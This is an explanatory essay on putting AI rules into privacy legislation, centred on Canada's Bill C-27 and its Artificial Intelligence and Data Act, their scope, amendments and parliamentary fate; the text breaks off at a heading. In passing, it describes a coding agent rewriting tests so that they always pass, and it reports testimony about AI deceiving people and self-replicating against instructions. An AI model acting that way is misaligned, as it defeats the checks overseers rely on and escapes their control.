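# AI Risk Rules in Data Protection Legislation

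## Data protection law, AI risk and bills that join them

Data protection law, which Canadians and Americans usually call privacy law, governs how organisations collect, use and share information about identifiable people. Some legislators in Canada, the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have put rules on artificial intelligence into privacy bills, while others have left the subject, wholly or partly, to existing privacy laws and regulators.

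Data protection law applies when an organisation handles information about a person, so it covers only some of the dangers of AI. A model could learn to write a working cyberattack from software manuals and public code alone, without any personal data. But software that refuses people loans or flags them for a fraud investigation depends on personal data, and privacy regulators were dealing with it long before chatbots were widely known. This overlap gives legislatures a reason to address both subjects in one bill, though a bill that starts from privacy may end up with rules for the loan software and very little for the model that writes cyberattacks.

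### How data protection law works

Data protection law applies to personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. This includes names, as well as phone location histories and customer numbers if someone can tie them to an individual. Weather readings are normally not personal data. Most of the law stops applying to a dataset once nobody can reasonably link it to anyone.

The rights belong to the person the data describe, whether or not she is a customer of the organisation using them. A bank that buys a file on her from a data broker has duties to her even if she has never dealt with the bank. Those duties fall mainly on the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, while contractors that process data on its behalf have lighter duties. A firm that writes and sells software without handling data about people may have no duties under this law. This matters for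 AI because the company that develops a model is often not the company that uses it.

An organisation also needs a justification for using the data. Under PIPEDA, Canada's federal privacy law for the private sector, the usual justification is consent. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent is one of several legal bases, which also include a contract with the person and a legal obligation. People can ask for a copy of their data and have mistakes corrected. For riskier uses, many statutes require an impact assessment, a documented review of a system's risks and safeguards, usually before the organisation starts using the system. A data protection authority, the public body that enforces the law, investigates complaints and in many countries can impose fines.

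A woman applies online for a car loan. The bank's software uses her income, address and payment history to estimate a 12% chance that she will default. This step is profiling, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The software then refuses her, as it does every applicant above 10%, without any employee opening her file. This is automated decision-making, the use of software to make, or largely make, a decision about a person.

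Profiling and automated decision-making can occur separately. If a bank's software scores a loan applicant, and a loan officer reads the score, calls her employer and makes up his own mind, the bank has profiled her but a human has decided. Software that rejects every applicant under 21 decides automatically without predicting anything about them. It is harder to classify a decision when the officer has the power to overrule the score but approves it 400 times a day. Statutes draw the line in different places, and Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing.

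The ordinary tools of data protection law are useful to this applicant. If she gets access to her file, she may find a missed payment that belongs to someone with the same name, and she can have it removed. A decent impact assessment would have made the bank ask, before launch, whether postcodes were acting as a proxy for ethnicity. These tools address only indirectly whether the model predicts default well.

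### Three kinds of AI risk

Data harms are harms from the handling of personal data or from decisions based on it. They include exposure, surveillance and being refused a loan because of a stranger's missed payment.

Capability risk comes from what an AI system can do or help someone do, whether or not personal data is involved. Suppose a criminal asks a general-purpose AI model to find an unnoticed flaw in a hospital's records system and write code that exploits it. The danger comes from the model's skill at finding flaws.

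An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. For example, a company might tell a coding agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent might rewrite the tests so that they always pass. Such a failure involves no misuse by an outsider and need not involve personal data.

One event can involve more than one of these. If the criminal steals patient files, that causes data harm, and data protection law applies to the hospital because it had a duty to secure its records. The theft does not make that law apply to the developer whose model found the flaw. The privacy regulator may still have authority over the developer for a different reason, since the text used to train large models usually contains some personal data. But that authority covers how the developer obtained and uses the data. Correcting someone's birth date, for example, does not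 make the model any less able to attack hospitals.

### Four forms of bundling

Bundling means putting AI rules and privacy rules in one bill, one statute or one regulator's mandate. A looser form is to present separate AI and privacy bills as a package. The form affects what the rules can cover and what happens to them if they lose political support.

A privacy bill can include a separate AI act. The third part of Canada's Bill C-27, for example, was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. Such an act has its own definitions, so it can cover systems that use no personal data. Legislators still vote on the whole bill, so the AI act fails if the bill does not pass.

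An AI clause in a privacy statute is much narrower than a standalone AI law. It usually has the same trigger, exemptions and regulator as the rest of the statute. This makes it easy to draft, but it normally doesn't cover AI systems that don't process personal data.

Sometimes a privacy agency writes the AI rules, as the California Privacy Protection Agency did for automated decisions. The legislature passes a privacy statute that delegates the details to the agency, so legislators do not have to vote on the AI rules themselves. The debate then shifts to how much authority the agency has.

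Finally, a government can present separate bills as a package. The European Commission's "Digital Omnibus" contains two proposals, one for AI law and one for data law. Each can pass, stall or change without the other, though negotiators may still trade concessions between the two.

### How joining two subjects can help or sink a bill

Gilbert's *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process* distinguishes two ways a combined bill can pass when one of its parts would have failed alone. In logrolling, legislators trade votes. Each supports something she mildly dislikes to get something she badly wants, and a majority ends up better off. In riding, a well-placed legislator attaches an unpopular provision to a popular bill and offers the provision's opponents nothing in return. A majority ends up worse off than if the popular bill had passed alone.

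An example with a three-member legislature shows the difference. The invented numbers below are the values that members A, B and C, in that order, place on each part of a bill. A member votes yes if their total is above zero.

| Case | Privacy part | AI part | Both together | Vote on the package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of votes | +3, −1, −1 | −1, +3, −1 | +2, +2, −2 | Passes 2–1 |
| Popular part carries a disputed one | +3, +3, −1 | −1, −1, +3 | +2, +2, +2 | Passes 3–0 |
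| Disputed part sinks a popular one | +3, +3, −1 | −4, −4, +3 | −1, −1, +2 | Fails 1–2 |

In the exchange, both parts would have lost separately. In the riding case, the vote is unanimous, but A and B would each have preferred the privacy part alone. They accept the package only because someone else controls what comes to a vote; they would remove the AI part if they could. The failed package differs from the riding case only in how much A and B dislike the AI rules, and that difference is enough to defeat a popular privacy reform.

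The other drawback of a combined bill is delay, which the table doesn't show. A committee must hear witnesses and work through amendments on both technical subjects before either part can move, so finished provisions on one subject are held up until the other is ready.

More than forty US states have constitutional rules that limit a bill to a single subject, largely to prevent these manoeuvres. The rules are a weaker barrier to combining AI and privacy in one bill than they sound, because "data" is a very broad subject. Gilbert quotes a California judge who observed that almost any two measures share a subject if it is defined abstractly enough.

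### What research on omnibus bills found

Political scientists have studied bundling mostly through omnibus bills, which enact or amend several laws at once. Krutz (2001) made the first large systematic count in *Hitching a Ride*, a study of the US Congress. He started with 1,180 major bills from 1949 to 1994, chosen mainly by how much space they got in a congressional yearbook. He classed a bill as omnibus if it covered at least three of 19 broad policy topics, or ten of 224 narrower ones, and was also more than one standard deviation longer than the average major bill. He found 242 omnibus bills, over 98% of which became law.

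He then followed 3,190 bills that Congress seriously considered between 1979 and 1994. Leaders had folded 511 of them (16%) into omnibus bills. Of these, 98% became law, compared with 28% of the rest.

Leaders chose which bills went into packages, so that gap doesn't measure the effect of bundling. They built packages that were meant to pass, typically around what Krutz calls a nucleus, a core such as the federal budget that has wide support or that Congress can't easily do without. Some of the 511 bills would presumably have passed anyway, and many of the others might have hurt the chances of any package that included them.

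Krutz used logistic regression to estimate how each feature of a bill changed its probability of being included in a package. For a bill with otherwise even odds, opposition in Congress raised that probability by 30 percentage points, and opposition from the president raised it by 39. Jurisdiction over some policy areas was fragmented among many committees, and bills from an area one standard deviation more fragmented than average gained 36 points. Bills one standard deviation more prominent than average lost 44 points, the largest effect in the model.

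Krutz argues that legislators and presidents tolerate packages for middling items but expect a proper debate on big ones. He thought party leaders would probably never attach something the size of President Clinton's health care plan to a budget bill. Middling items can still matter a good deal. For example, a 1986 budget package gave American workers the right to keep an employer's group health insurance for up to 18 months after leaving a job.

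AI rules only partly fit this pattern. They have opponents, and several committees can usually claim jurisdiction over them. Both traits made inclusion more likely in Krutz's data, but AI rules are also prominent, which made it much less likely.

Interviews in *Just How Unorthodox?* (Reynolds and Hanson, 2023) complicate the finding about opposition. They were held in 2019 with ten people who had experience of US omnibus spending bills, eight of them current or former congressional staff. Party leaders made the final choice of add-ons, but they rarely accepted one without approval from the committee responsible for its subject, and both parties in both chambers had to agree. Leaders looked for add-ons that would gain votes and rejected those that would lose votes. A Senate leadership aide wanted add-ons to be "well-known, well-studied", a description few AI proposals would meet.

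This probably doesn't contradict Krutz's finding that opposition made a bill more likely to be added to a package. Krutz counted a bill as opposed if the yearbook reported a specific source of opposition to it. The staff whom Reynolds and Hanson interviewed described small public-land bills that a handful of senators kept blocking. Such bills have determined opponents but barely reduce a package's chance of passing, while broadly opposed bills may reduce it more. The staff also described softening provisions that the other party disliked, so a rule passed in a package may have lost some of its content.

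Krutz tested whether omnibus bills increase a legislature's overall output, using the 23 two-year Congresses from 1949 to 1994. Congress passed more landmark laws when omnibus bills made up a larger share of major bills, even after he controlled for divided government, the budget deficit, the start of a presidential term and the activist years of the 1960s and 1970s. The result also held when he measured landmark laws as a share of all important proposals, including those that failed. But the sample is small, and some of the landmark laws were themselves omnibus bills, so part of the correlation is automatic. In an earlier book on Senate spending bills, Hanson concluded more modestly that omnibus packages help a weak majority party pass a budget and avoid damaging votes on amendments, but that the party generally can't use them to push through the policies it prefers.

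Combining bills has become normal in Congress. Volden, Wiseman and colleagues, in *Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes*, found that more bills now become law inside other measures than on their own. Casas, Denny and Wilkerson (2020), in *More Effective Than We Thought*, had already found that Senate bills were more likely to be enacted as parts of House laws than on their own.

### How far the findings transfer

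The American results depend on omnibus bills having a nucleus that has to pass, which most bills that join AI to privacy lack. A government may have to close its offices if it fails to pass its budget, but if it fails to pass a privacy bill, it carries on under the old privacy law. Most of these bills would also not count as omnibus under Krutz's definition, since privacy and AI make at most two topics. They come closer to the Canadian parliamentary usage that Massicotte reports in *Omnibus Bills in Theory and Practice*, in which an omnibus bill amends, repeals or enacts several acts and contains separate but related initiatives.

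The role of omnibus bills also depends on party discipline. Massicotte argues that where a single party controls the legislature, these bills save time, by replacing many debates with one, and embarrass the opposition, which must either accept measures it hates or vote against measures the public likes. They do not aim at wider agreement, because the government already has the votes. A high passage rate under a majority government is therefore weak evidence that bundling helps bills pass, as the parts would mostly have passed anyway. Bargaining plays some role under minority government. Massicotte suggests that Canada's minority governments of 2004 to 2011 used large budget bills partly to survive, since a mixed package made it less likely that every opposition party would unite against them on one issue.

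Concerns about committee time in other omnibus bills apply fairly well to bills that join data protection and AI risk. When a Canadian budget bill of 2012 combined fisheries, unemployment insurance and environmental law, Massicotte objected that a finance committee was unlikely to examine it properly, while the opposition's specialists sat on other committees. In Israel, the yearly omnibus law that accompanies the budget also goes as a unit to one committee, usually Finance, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *The Economic Arrangements Bill*. Scrutiny can also suffer before a bill reaches any committee. A post on Verfassungsblog (2025) criticised the European Commission for skipping impact assessments for its omnibus proposals on grounds so general that they would excuse almost any such proposal.

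In countries with a dominant executive, governments can use omnibus bills to get around parliament or weaken it. *Omnibus legislation* (2026) describes governments doing this in its comparison of Turkey, Indonesia and Hungary.

Parliaments can also remove subjects from omnibus bills or split the bills up. Bar-Siman-Tov (2026) compared Israel's omnibus laws from the ten years before and the ten years after a 2004 court decision that opened them to judicial review, and found that the Knesset, Israel's parliament, began removing subjects from the drafts. Canada's best-known case did not involve a court. In March 1982 the Conservative opposition wanted the government to divide an energy bill. When the Speaker declined to order it, the Conservatives refused to come in for a vote, and the bells that summon members rang for two weeks. The government then split the bill into eight.

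## What Canada's Bill C-27 would have required of AI systems

Canada's Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry introduced Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, in June 2022. The bill never became law. It would have created three acts, which *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022) describes for members of Parliament.

The Consumer Privacy Protection Act would have replaced PIPEDA's privacy rules. Consent would have remained the usual justification for using personal data, but people would have gained a right to have their data erased, and the Privacy Commissioner could have ordered organisations to comply. The maximum fine would have risen from C$100,000 to C$25 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever was higher. The Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal Act would have set up a tribunal to hear appeals from the commissioner's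 decisions and impose the penalties the commissioner recommended. The government had introduced earlier versions of both acts in 2020 as Bill C-11, which died when Parliament was dissolved in August 2021.

University of Ottawa law professor Scassa (2023) writes in *Regulating AI in Canada* that the new Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) surprised many people because the government had not consulted the public on it. Six months earlier, the prime minister's instructions to the minister had mentioned AI only in connection with standards, innovation and research.

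Bill C-27 dealt with AI in two proposed acts. The Consumer Privacy Protection Act would have given people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, so an applicant refused a car loan by a bank's software could have asked for one. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) would have put duties on businesses but given the applicant nothing to invoke, and Scassa points out that it had no procedure for individuals or groups to file complaints.

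### Which systems AIDA covered

Bill C-27's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) would have regulated AI systems in trade across provincial or national borders. It would not have applied to government institutions or to products and services under the control of the defence minister or the heads of Canada's two main intelligence agencies.

AIDA's original definition of an AI system, which the law firm AHBL reproduces, covered any technology that applied machine learning or a similar technique to "data related to human activities" to generate content, decisions, recommendations or predictions. The data did not have to identify anyone, so AIDA started from a broader range of data than the privacy act in the same bill. The definition would have covered a chatbot trained on public web pages, but it might not have covered software that designs proteins from laboratory measurements, even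 if a criminal could use that software to design a toxin.

Most of the duties applied only to "high-impact" systems, which AIDA defined as systems that met criteria to be set in future regulations. In a March 2023 speech recorded on openparliament.ca, Green Party MP Elizabeth May complained that this was a tautology and asked when anyone would know what the bill meant. In committee testimony, also on openparliament.ca, Carole Piovesan argued that everyday systems such as GPS carry no significant risk of harm and that a law needs a threshold to separate them from other systems. That is a good reason to have a threshold, but it does not justify leaving the criteria out of the bill.

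Cabinet would also have decided how companies should reduce risk, how they should anonymise data, who could audit them and how most of the penalty scheme worked. The government called this "agile" regulation. Scassa replies that agility comes from a regulator that can experiment and learn, and AIDA created no such body. She also warns that a law can remain incomplete for years if its regulations are not written. Canada's anti-spam law of 2010 included a right to sue that had not taken effect twelve years later, because the government had not drafted the regulations it depended on.

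According to a later policy paper, the Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, officials would weigh factors including the severity of possible harms, the scale of use, whether people could realistically opt out, and whether another law already covered the risk. Systems "of interest" included software that screens applicants for jobs or credit, biometric identification, online recommendation systems and autonomous driving. The government expected to need at least two years after the bill passed to consult, draft the first regulations and bring them into force.

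### Duties, penalties and criminal offences

Bill C-27 would have made anyone who designed, developed, offered or ran an AI system "responsible" for it. If the regulations had classed credit screening as high-impact, for example, a bank and the firm that built its loan software would both have been responsible for a high-impact system.

Bill C-27 would have required companies responsible for a high-impact AI system to identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm or biased output, and to monitor whether their measures worked. They would have had to keep records of those measures and of their reasons for classifying the system as high-impact. They would also have had to publish a plain-language description of the system on a website, including the steps taken to limit its risks. If the system caused "material harm", or was likely to, they would have had to notify the minister as soon as feasible.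 The bill left the definition of "material harm" to regulations.

The bill would have let the minister demand the records and, with reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, order an audit at the company's expense. The minister could then have ordered changes in response to the audit. If a high-impact system posed a serious risk of imminent harm, the minister could have ordered the company to stop using it.

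Some duties extended beyond high-impact systems. Anyone responsible for an AI system had to assess whether it was high-impact. A business that used anonymised data in its AI work also had to set rules for anonymising the data and managing them afterwards. Scassa objects that AIDA's data rules addressed the risk of people being re-identified but did not require the data to be of good quality or fit for their purpose.

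A company that broke these rules would have faced a fine of up to $10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever was higher. It could have avoided conviction by showing that it had exercised due diligence. AIDA would also have allowed administrative penalties, which do not require a prosecution, but it left the amounts and procedure to regulations.

AIDA's second part created criminal offences that applied to every AI system, high-impact or not:

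- possessing or using personal data to build or run an AI system while knowing or believing that the data came from a crime;
- making a system available while knowing that it was likely to cause serious physical or psychological harm to someone, or substantial damage to an individual's property, or being reckless about this, if the harm then occurred;
- making a system available with intent to defraud the public and cause an individual substantial economic loss, if the loss then occurred.

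Companies would have faced fines of up to $25 million or 5% of global revenue, and individuals up to five years less a day in prison.

The recklessness offence was the original bill's clearest way of addressing capability risk. If a developer ignored strong evidence that its model would help people attack hospitals, and a patient died in such an attack, prosecutors could have tried to charge the developer. But they could have done so only after the death, and they would have had to prove that use of the model caused it. AIDA would not have required the developer to look for such evidence beforehand unless the regulations classed the model as high-impact.

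### A definition of harm limited to individuals

AIDA's definition of harm covered "physical or psychological harm to an individual", damage to an individual's property, and financial loss to an individual. It defined biased output separately, as output that unjustifiably treats an individual adversely on grounds that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits, such as race or sex.

This definition covered large disasters that harmed individuals, such as a cyberattack that injured ten thousand patients. It left out damage that does not fall on any particular person. Fake videos can distort an election without costing a voter money or causing her psychological injury, and an attack can wipe a city's servers, which belong to no individual.

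In early 2024, Ignacio Cofone, a law professor at McGill University, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, which was studying the bill, that its definition of harm should include harms to groups, including harms to democracy, and harms to dignity, such as the misrepresentation of minorities. He said that when a biased hiring system rejects someone, it is very hard to know whether she was rejected because of the bias, but the effect on her group is easier to see.

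The government gave a partial answer in its companion document. It argued that many individuals could suffer the same harm at once, which would make the harm more severe, and that the duty to reduce bias would protect whole communities. This answer works fairly well for hiring, because a company would have had to reduce the risk of biased output whether or not any applicant could prove a loss. It does not address harm to elections or public institutions.

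Scassa sees in AIDA a preference for harms that are easy to quantify, such as lost income and damaged property, over harms such as alienation or entrenched poverty. She notes that under the federal government's own directive on automated decision-making, officials are to consider effects on communities and on the sustainability of ecosystems. The government was therefore already using a broader definition of harm when it wrote AIDA.

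### How little connected AIDA to the privacy acts

Although the three acts shared a bill, AIDA depended very little on the other two. It borrowed its definition of personal information from the Consumer Privacy Protection Act. It let the minister share information with the Privacy Commissioner, but also with the human rights, competition and telecommunications regulators. The offence of using unlawfully obtained personal data concerned privacy, but it didn't rely on the new privacy act because it covered data obtained through any federal or provincial offence.

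The closest link between the Consumer Privacy Protection Act and AIDA was anonymised data, which the privacy act excluded and AIDA covered. Scassa thought this division untidy. The privacy act defined anonymisation as an irreversible change that leaves nobody identifiable by any means, while AIDA did not define it. AIDA also did not apply to many of the organisations that hold anonymised data, so some of that data would have had no regulator.

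The Privacy Commissioner and the new tribunal would have handled enforcement of the privacy act. AIDA would have been enforced separately, and the tribunal would have had no jurisdiction over it. Cabinet could have brought AIDA into force on a separate date. A drafter could have made AIDA its own bill by referring to PIPEDA in its definition of personal information and adjusting a few other references.

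Cofone offered a reason to handle the two subjects together anyway. AI, he said, affects privacy law more closely than it affects any other statute. He wanted the privacy act to state that personal information includes what software infers about people, such as their sexuality or politics from the music they listen to. That amendment would have addressed a real AI problem, and it belonged entirely in the privacy act.

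### The AI and Data Commissioner

AIDA would have made a minister its regulator, by default the Minister of Industry. The minister could have chosen to appoint a senior official from the same department as Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner, and to delegate to that official any of the minister's powers except making regulations.

The AI commissioner would have had no security of tenure, unlike the Privacy Commissioner, whose current holder received a seven-year term in 2022. Scassa observes that the role would have consisted essentially of assisting the minister. AIDA also provided for an advisory committee, but the minister could decide whether to publish its advice.

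Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department that would have administered the rules, also promotes the Canadian AI industry. According to government figures, Ottawa had allocated $568 million to its national AI strategy. Scassa objected that one minister would write the rules, enforce them and encourage the companies subject to them. A minister who had just announced funding for a company would face a conflict of interest if an audit of its product went badly.

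The companion document defended the arrangement by arguing that policy and enforcement needed to develop together as the technology changed. Under its plan, the commissioner would begin with education and assistance, then take on enforcement once businesses had adjusted. The argument has some merit in a new field, where rule-makers have a lot to learn from early cases. But an independent commissioner could also report those lessons to the minister, so the argument supports close contact more than putting both jobs in one department.

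### The amendments of November 2023

The minister, François-Philippe Champagne, announced in September 2023 that he would accept changes, and sent the committee the full text of the amendments on 28 November. In an accompanying guide, ISED (2023) reported that the most consistent request had been for more clarity. The amendments replaced most of AIDA's core regulatory provisions.

Proposed amendments to Bill C-27 would have removed the reference to human activities from the definition of an AI system. Any system that used a model to make inferences and generate output would then have qualified, including protein-design software.

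A schedule listed seven classes of high-impact use, which cabinet could change by regulation:

1. decisions about employment, from recruitment to dismissal;
2. decisions about whether to provide services to a person, at what price and in what order;
3. biometric identification without consent, and the use of biometric data to assess behaviour or state of mind;
4. moderation and ranking of content on online platforms;
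5. health care and emergency services, apart from medical devices that other rules cover;
6. decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the people before them;
7. assistance to police in their law enforcement work.

ISED justified the first two classes by the right to equality and freedom from discrimination, which it called the cornerstone of AIDA. It also cited discrimination in its reasons for most of the other classes. The list omitted autonomous driving, which the companion document had mentioned, as well as cyberattacks, weapons and the control of power grids. Cabinet could have added these later, because it would have had to consider effects on the economy and on society generally before adding a class.

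The amendments also divided duties along the supply chain, because developers had worried about being held responsible for how customers used their products. A firm that supplied a model for loan software had to document its data, prepare a technical summary called a model card, and reduce the risk of biased output. The firm that built the finished product from the model had to assess foreseeable uses, reduce the risks, test whether its measures worked, and build in features for human oversight. The bank that ran the product had to supervise it and collect feedback from users. If the bank found that the software had caused serious harm, or that the safeguards against such harm were failing, it had to stop using the software, report to the commissioner, and fix the problem before resuming. According to ISED, this rule also covered near misses in which only luck had prevented an injury.

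General-purpose systems got their own duties, whether or not anyone used them for a purpose on the schedule. Before release, a developer had to:

- assess the adverse impacts of any reasonably foreseeable use;
- take measures against the risks of harm or biased output, and test them;
- describe the system's capabilities and limitations in plain language;
- make its best efforts to ensure that people could recognise the output as AI-generated;
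- have a qualified third party assess its compliance.

Bill C-27 would have given anyone operating an AI system continuing duties to reduce risks and report serious incidents. It would also have let the minister order a general-purpose system off the market if the system posed a risk of imminent and serious harm.

These rules were the part of AIDA most likely to cover risks from a model's capabilities. A company preparing to release a model that was good at finding software flaws could hardly have argued that criminal hacking was unforeseeable, so it would have had to install safeguards and test them before launch. But ISED's explanation focused on disinformation and synthetic media, and the text did not mention cyberattacks or weapons. The text also set no threshold for the most capable models, so a company would have had the same duties for a modest chatbot as for a frontier model unless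 later regulations distinguished between them.

The old definition of harm also limited the new duties. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27*, a consolidated text that Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice (2023) prepared for their law firm, shows the definition unchanged. A developer would have had to assess "adverse impacts", a phrase broad enough to include damage to elections or to a hospital's computers, but to reduce only the risks of harm and biased output, both of which were defined in terms of individuals. It could therefore have identified and recorded a threat to an election without doing anything to reduce it.

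The bill may also have left a gap for open models. The duties for general-purpose AI applied to systems, which the new definition described as using a model, and the separate duties for models covered only those supplied for high-impact systems. A developer that published a powerful model for anyone to download, without a chatbot or other product around it, could have argued that neither set of duties applied. According to the companion document, publishing a model alone would not have counted as making an AI system available under the original bill either.

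Misalignment received even less attention. The amendments would have required high-impact systems, such as hiring software, to perform "reliably and as intended", even in unusual conditions, which is close to what alignment researchers want. The requirements for general-purpose systems omitted this, although an autonomous coding agent has far more opportunity to pursue the wrong aim than a program that ranks résumés. The general duty to reduce risks might have covered some misalignment failures, if they were foreseeable and injured someone.

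The rewrite also replaced the original duty on anonymised data with a rule that AI systems must disclose that they are AI to people who might mistake them for human. This removed the closest link between AIDA and the Consumer Privacy Protection Act. Regulations on the data used to develop AI could have restored some protection, but the text did not guarantee this.

The commissioner would have become considerably stronger, with powers to order or conduct audits, enter business premises, copy data and test models. If the minister requested an audit without reasonable grounds, the commissioner would have had to refuse and explain why in writing. A public annual report would also have been required. But the commissioner would still have been an ISED official, and only the minister could have ordered a company to correct its practices or withdraw a system.

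Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, told the committee that this was an improvement but still left the government's roles as funder and regulator too close together. She proposed an office fully independent of the department, with enough staff and the power to impose penalties. She also wanted companies to assess how high-impact systems affect human rights, and suggested publishing part of the results.

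### The dispute over advanced AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, founder of the Montreal research institute Mila, appeared before the committee with Cofone and Régis. He thought AI with superhuman abilities might arrive within two decades, possibly within a few years. He broadly supported AIDA and preferred an imperfect law to a long delay, but he wanted three changes.

He asked for a registry that would apply as soon as the bill passed, without waiting two years for regulations. Developers of systems above a certain level of capability would have to tell the government about their safety and security measures. He wanted the high-impact list to include national security risks and threats to society, and named some capabilities that worried him: helping with cyberattacks or weapons, deceiving people at least as well as a human could, and self-replicating against instructions. He also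 wanted developers to register a system and demonstrate its safety before they finished training it. ISED, however, had specified that the government's text would not require companies to show compliance during research and development.

A committee member asked whether the bill would make Canadians safer from criminals who misuse AI. Bengio answered that it would make legitimate Canadian companies protect their systems from theft. But he said criminals could still use systems from elsewhere, so Canada would also need treaties.

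On 14 February 2024 a witness for the Centre for Digital Rights, a Canadian advocacy group, attacked the focus on existential harms, or threats to humanity's survival. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, the witness called such harms "unquantifiable, indeterminate and unidentifiable" and described the focus on them as industry gaslighting. The witness argued that it drew attention away from mass surveillance, misinformation and discrimination in housing, job advertising and sentencing. Thousands of recorded incidents supported the concern about present harms. The witness also wanted AIDA to cover harms to groups, called for a fully independent commissioner, and urged the committee to separate AIDA from the bill and start again.

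The appeal to recorded incidents is the stronger part of this argument, because a committee has limited time and can reasonably begin with harms that have already happened. The complaint that existential harms can't be quantified is weaker, because it applies equally to the damage to democracy that the same witness wanted covered. It also doesn't apply to much of what Bengio proposed, since a regulator can test whether a model writes working attack code without taking any view on human extinction.

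Parliament could have added both harms to groups to the definition of harm and dangerous capabilities to the schedule. A definition that included harm to society would have served both purposes. The practical disagreement was about whether to repair AIDA or replace it. Bengio wanted to pass the bill and improve the rules as the technology developed, while Scassa had already recommended that Canada scrap AIDA and hold a proper consultation before replacing it.

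## How Bill C-27 went through Parliament and died

Bill C-11, the government's 2020 privacy bill, did not include an AI act, but it still failed. The 2021 election ended it before the House of Commons had voted on it at second reading, the stage at which members approve a bill in principle and send it to a committee. Geist (2022), a law professor who follows Canadian digital policy, thought Bill C-27 looked so much like its predecessor that he compared its launch to Groundhog Day. He expected similar opposition and complained that the government seemed indifferent to privacy.

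### One bill, two votes

Before the House had voted on Bill C-27, the New Democratic Party (NDP) challenged its combination of privacy and AI. On 22 November 2022, NDP MP Peter Julian asked the Speaker to use Standing Order 69.1, which allows separate votes on parts of a bill that are not closely related. In his speech, recorded on openparliament.ca, he accepted that the privacy act and the tribunal act belonged together, but said AI was "its own beast in a way" and Parliament should study it separately. The Conservatives agreed, pointing out that AIDA referred to the rest of the bill only once, to borrow a definition of personal information.

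The government replied the next day that privacy protection was the theme of all three parts of the bill. Its spokesman described the bill as a framework for protecting Canadians' privacy from AI, and warned that dividing it would keep members from considering all the risks AI posed to personal information. To defend a single bill, the government had to present its AI act, AIDA, as a privacy measure, although the act also covered physical injury and damage to property.

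On 28 November, the Speaker ruled that the House would vote once on the two privacy parts and once on AIDA. According to the text on openparliament.ca, the Speaker accepted that the use and protection of personal information was a broad theme of the whole bill, but found that a shared theme was not enough without more cross-references. The ruling relied on a 2018 decision by an earlier Speaker, Geoff Regan, who had asked whether the standing order was only for obviously unrelated matters or also let members decide on specific initiatives when a bill contained a variety of measures.

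The ruling did not split the bill. Members still debated all three acts together, and the same committee would receive whatever they approved. If they had rejected AIDA, though, the Speaker would have ordered a reprint of the bill before it went to committee.

On 24 April 2023 the House approved the privacy parts by 205 votes to 109 and AIDA by 203 to 112. The Liberals, the NDP, the Bloc Québécois and the Greens supported both, and the Conservatives opposed both, according to the party breakdown on openparliament.ca. The House of Commons' *Journals No. 183* (2023) shows that only one member changed sides. Kevin Vuong, an independent, voted for the privacy parts and against AIDA. The totals also differed because two Liberals missed the AIDA vote, another Liberal missed the privacy vote, and two Conservatives voted only on AIDA.

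AIDA therefore had enough support to pass second reading without the privacy reform. That vote approved only the principle of the act, and members could vote yes in the hope of rewriting it in committee. The Conservatives voted against the privacy parts even though they could have supported them separately, which casts doubt on the idea that they would have backed those parts if the government had dropped AIDA.

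### The campaign to split the bill

The Conservatives tried twice to divide the bill itself. On 15 June 2023 they proposed turning it into three bills. In openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #214*, their MP Rick Perkins complained that the government had taken a modest rewrite of Bill C-11 and "bolted on" an AI act. But he spent more of his speech on the privacy parts, objecting to a "legitimate interest" exception that would let companies use personal data without consent, and to a tribunal on which only three of the six members would need to know anything about privacy law. The Liberals called the motion a filibuster, and a Bloc member called it a stunt to delay other business.

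The second attempt came on 30 November 2023, two days after the minister sent the committee his rewrite of AIDA. Michelle Rempel Garner noted that it was the first anniversary of ChatGPT. She said debating AIDA was like debating rules for scribes after the invention of the printing press. The comparison suited the 2022 text better than the new amendments, which included duties for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. According to openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #259*, she then moved to adjourn the debate, which she said would have allowed a vote on the split. The House defeated her motion.

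Distrust of the Conservatives' motives probably hurt the effort to split the bill. In September 2024 Jean-Denis Garon of the Bloc told the committee that his party had always wanted to divide it and pass it in pieces. Quebec had already updated its own privacy law, and he worried that the federal rules would be inconsistent with it. The NDP had asked to study the parts separately as early as 2022. These parties and the Conservatives outnumbered the Liberals in the House, but they never united behind a motion.

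Business groups wanted the bill split mainly so that the privacy act could pass quickly. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) had recommended a split in September 2023. Its representatives testified the following month that companies were worried about a patchwork of provincial privacy laws and about whether Canada's protections would remain equivalent to the EU's (openparliament.ca). They wanted the committee to build on the Speaker's ruling and let the privacy act proceed while the government consulted further on AIDA. CPA Canada, an accountants' body, also feared that AIDA would delay the privacy act, which had already been through extensive consultation.

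Civil society groups were less supportive of the privacy act. In a joint letter on Canada Commons, several of them asked the minister to remove AIDA from the bill, partly to give the committee time for the rest, which they said raised serious privacy concerns of its own. They warned him that their focus on AIDA did not mean they accepted the other parts.

By March 2024 some critics feared the committee would press ahead regardless. In *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package*, Balsillie, Clement and colleagues (2024) called AIDA "fundamentally broken" but still proposed amendments, which they likened to patching the wings of an aircraft unfit to fly. They wanted human rights assessments for all AI systems and a ban on uses such as facial recognition in public places. The Chamber, by contrast, complained that the minister's amendments had already moved AIDA away from a risk-based approach. Business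 and civil society could agree on removing AIDA from the bill, but they would have disagreed about what should replace it, and probably about the privacy act too.

Not everyone supported splitting the bill. Tech Newsday's *Experts urge changes to proposed Canadian privacy, AI laws before today's hearing* reports that 75 AI experts urged Parliament in April 2023 to pass AIDA quickly despite its possible flaws.

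### Hearings on amendments nobody had seen

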